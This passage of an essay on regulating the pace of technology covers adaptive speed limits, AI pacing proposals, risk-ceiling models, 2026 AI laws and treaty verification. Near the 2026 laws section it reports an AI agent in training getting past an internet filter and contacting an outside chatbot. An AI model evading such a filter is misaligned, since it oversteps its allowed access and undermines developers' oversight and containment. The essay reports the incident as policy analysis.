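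An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a rule, but they may not do it well. The US Congress repeatedly renewed some surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to expire in 2005, and let its 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapse after ten years. An expiry date is more useful if the law also requires someone to collect evidence before the vote.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers to speed up defensive technologies. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called this "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for defensive. It is a form of differential technological development that also tries to avoid concentrating power. His examples include better indoor air filtering, which would slow any epidemic, and software that programmers can prove free of certain faults. Winter and Bullock argue more generally that some policies reduce risk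 without meaningfully slowing innovation.

Support for defences is the only design in the table that stops no trials, so critics of regulation should find it the easiest to accept. But a defence may not exist or may arrive too late. Some defences, such as programs that find software faults, also help attackers. Buterin himself later suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

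### Learning from use and learning from waiting

A fixed limit doesn't change as people learn more about a technology. They can learn by using it or scaling it up and watching what happens. They can also learn by waiting, because researchers keep studying existing systems and slow side effects appear.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman model a society that gradually learns whether a technology can cause a disaster, even if no one adopts it. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, and usually faster as time passes without a disaster. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage. The economist Joshua Gans assumes instead that people learn from adoption itself, which generally favours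 faster adoption.

Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being good, in which case full use brings a benefit of 50 a year for two years. It has a 10% chance of being bad, in which case full use does harm of 300 a year and nobody can withdraw it once it is released at any scale. Releasing it fully at once has an expected value of 30. Starting with a one-year trial at a tenth of the scale, which shows for certain whether the technology is good or bad, raises the expected value to 43.5. Waiting a year without a trial has an expected value of 45 if people learn the truth anyway and 15 if they don't. The trial is therefore better unless waiting has more than a 95% chance of revealing the truth.

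Critics of regulation are right in this example because a small trial can do only a little harm. If the trial could set off the whole disaster, its expected value would be −10.5, and it would be better never to use the technology.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is more eager than society to scale up, because others bear part of the harm or because it gets a disproportionate share of the gains. The regulator does not know what the firm will learn or how eager it is, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

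That rule is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. To set it, the regulator works out what it would do if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. The argument for this has two steps:

1. The firm may know nothing that the regulator does not. No rule can then do better than direct control, so no rule can promise more.
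2. If the firm does know more, it may choose to go slower than the cap, because it has learned something worrying or wants to be able to stop later. Since the firm is more eager than society, society also gains from its caution. The result is therefore at least as good as direct control.

A tax on development may not protect against rare, extreme harms. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) argue that each period without a disaster makes a firm slightly more optimistic, so it may keep paying the tax and keep developing the technology after society would have wanted it to stop. They recommend free experimentation up to a hard limit, which resembles a regulatory sandbox. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of sandbox for financial technology, and the EU AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

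Of the rules with the best worst-case result, the speed limit is also the only one that a regulator would never later want to replace, so it does not depend on officials binding their successors.

The model assumes a regulator who wants what society wants, can see how far the firm has gone, enforces the cap perfectly and raises it promptly when the news is good. An official who feared blame, like Miller's supervisor at the FDA, would raise the cap too slowly. The model also assumes that harm grows smoothly from zero as the technology scales up, which is more realistic for selling a chatbot than for training a superintelligence. If imitators take most of the gains from an invention, the firm may want to move more slowly than society would like, and a cap cannot make it go faster.

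### Pacing proposals and Gan's calculation

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about pacing. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed a week later, with four options for American companies:

- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, with all computing power serving customers
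- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable
- a lag of, for example, nine months on the models a company uses to do AI research
- a cap on existential risk, such as 1% per company per month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require pacing with little time to set it up.

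Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that slowing the growth of AI's abilities could allow an extra year or two for safety research, which he thinks today's models have made far more productive. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate worldwide.

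According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei had described transparency laws in January as the right place to start. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* also compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. As one of the leaders, his company might gain from rules that kept newcomers behind, so Andreessen could count him among the bootleggers.

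All these proposals depend on how much safety an extra month of research adds. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can promise to cap both the monthly risk and the length of the delay. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

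The hazard per month in his model is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S),

where h is the danger of having a model of a given ability, k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and S is the amount of safety knowledge. Going slower does not reduce the total danger from the steps, and it exposes people to each model for longer. It therefore helps mainly by giving S time to grow.

Without safety knowledge, the final model's h would be about 57 times Gan's ceiling, which is a hazard of 0.049 a month. To keep the promise, S must reach at least ln 57, or about 4. A company that used all its computing power for safety research would need at least 17.2 months to reach that level. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a year of delay. Since 17.2/30 is about 0.57, no plan can keep both promises if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as Gan's scenario assumes.

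Gan's own plan starts with a year in which the company does only safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

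The 13% loss understates how hard the plan would be on customers, who would receive nothing for the first 30 months. It looks small only because the services afterwards are so valuable. If every leading company did this, anyone who used their models to look for new drugs or start a business would have to manage without them during that time, and an enormous number of harmless trials would stop.

If safety research is as productive as assumed, other versions take less from customers. In one, the company does only safety research for 7.5 months and then serves customers while it develops. Customers still lose about half the value over the first two years but only 4.1% over five, and the risk is again 8%. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a milder rule that takes computing power only from customers, mostly early on, and delays no new ability.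 This rule cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts with a lower estimate.

The 75%, the 18 months and the year of permissible delay are judgements by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. Gan inferred the productivity of safety research from their judgement that a cap enforced by outside assessors would reduce the risk to about 40%. If half of what researchers learned from early models did not apply to later ones, his plan would need safety research to be more productive than he assumed.

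If safety research achieved nothing, a rule of minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would be exposed to dangerous models for longer. Anyone who thinks safety research is nearly useless should therefore either oppose this kind of slowing or want development to stop before the dangerous models exist. The ceiling alone also gives little protection, since a company that stayed just below it for 30 months could still have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe.

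### Laws and company pauses in 2026

The main laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to assess dangers and disclose information. They do not limit the speed of development or set a maximum level of risk.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the largest models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They do not need approval before release, but the European Commission can fine them and ask them to withdraw a model. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties apply to many more firms than the rules for the largest models, so the delay temporarily frees many ordinary experiments from them.

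California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. These laws stop almost no trials, and they can prevent a disaster only if someone acts on the reports. By contrast, Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, which may protect vulnerable patients but stops a whole class of trials whose harm would be local.

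A duty to test can be weak too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed US framework that would require a government centre, CAISI, to evaluate leading models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline, so the requirement would have little effect unless CAISI had enough staff to meet its deadlines.

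The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still, because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

Companies have slowed themselves more than any of these laws has required. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident of additional safeguards. Anthropic stopped its outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

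These pauses resemble an adaptive speed limit, since the companies slowed down when they got bad news. But each company set its own limit, and in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model the firm wants to go too fast. Anthropic had already dropped a promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI.

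### How a weak rule can backfire

Legislators can regulate the developers of general AI models or the firms that adapt those models for a particular use. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak rule applied only to the adapting firms can make products less safe.

A simple version of their model has one developer and one adapting firm. Customers pay 2 for each unit of safety in the final product, and the firms split the revenue equally. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product has a safety of 1 and each firm earns 0.75.

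Suppose the law requires the adapting firm to sell a product with a safety of at least 0.9. The developer can then choose to add no safety, because the adapting firm must meet the requirement anyway. Safety falls to 0.9, the developer's profit rises to 0.9 and the adapting firm's profit falls to 0.09. If the law instead requires at least 0.6 from the developer and 1.3 in the final product, safety rises to 1.3, the developer earns 0.94 and the adapting firm earns 0.81. Both firms gain because neither can leave safety to the other.

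This result depends on customers paying for safety. They may pay for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but they have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a global catastrophe. The model still gives a good reason to regulate the few large developers as well as the many firms that use their AI models.

### How long one country can pause

A country that slows its own companies may lose its lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a rival that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Catching up takes longer than six months because the rival has been learning from the leader's advances and has less to copy as it gets closer. In the simplest version of the model, such a rival gets about 80% of its progress from copying. The 12-month figure is another judgement by the AI Futures Project, so it does not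 show how long the United States could safely pause.

In Gan's scenario, a year's pause by the leader, with safety research, cuts the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A year's pause by both countries cuts it to 27%. A joint pause of two years cuts it to 7%, but only if the first country to finish then ends the danger in both. If the other country's project remains dangerous, the chance of catastrophe is 79%.

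National rules can raise the worldwide risk. A monthly ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the worldwide risk from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late, when AI is already very capable, which lets a less careful rival catch up at the most dangerous stage. Minimum shares of 5% for capability research and 25% for safety spread the delay out and lower the worldwide risk to 41%.

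### What a treaty must verify

A joint pause removes the danger of falling behind only if each country can tell whether the other is cheating. Under Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would both declare their computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and large training runs could take place only in audited centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a penalty for staying outside such a system, under which countries without certified rules for advanced AI could not import the most advanced chips.

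Inspectors also have to find cheating early enough for the other country to respond. This gets harder the longer a pause lasts, because chips keep improving and accumulating even if nobody trains a larger model. In Gan's example, a rival that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, but one that cheats after two years needs only 5.7. Countries would therefore have to spend more and more on monitoring, until the agreement was no longer worth the expense. In his main case, a planned pause of three years, this happens after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement stays worth the expense until about month 32, when too little of the pause remains for a cheat to catch up before development restarts. If the rival has as much computing power as the leader, the agreement is not worth the expense even at the start, unless monitoring is cheaper.

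Gan chose the values that countries place on survival and control, so these dates are illustrations. He also counts monitoring as successful if it makes cheating unattractive, which in the main case requires only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

The main reason to want a worldwide rule is that it would stop developers from moving to a more lenient country. But it would also end the variation between countries that Hanson thinks is already too small. A treaty could reduce this loss by limiting only the largest training runs and letting each country decide how to enforce the limit. One country might license developers, another might rely on auditors and insurance, and others could copy whichever worked better. But countries could not learn this way whether the limit itself was necessary.
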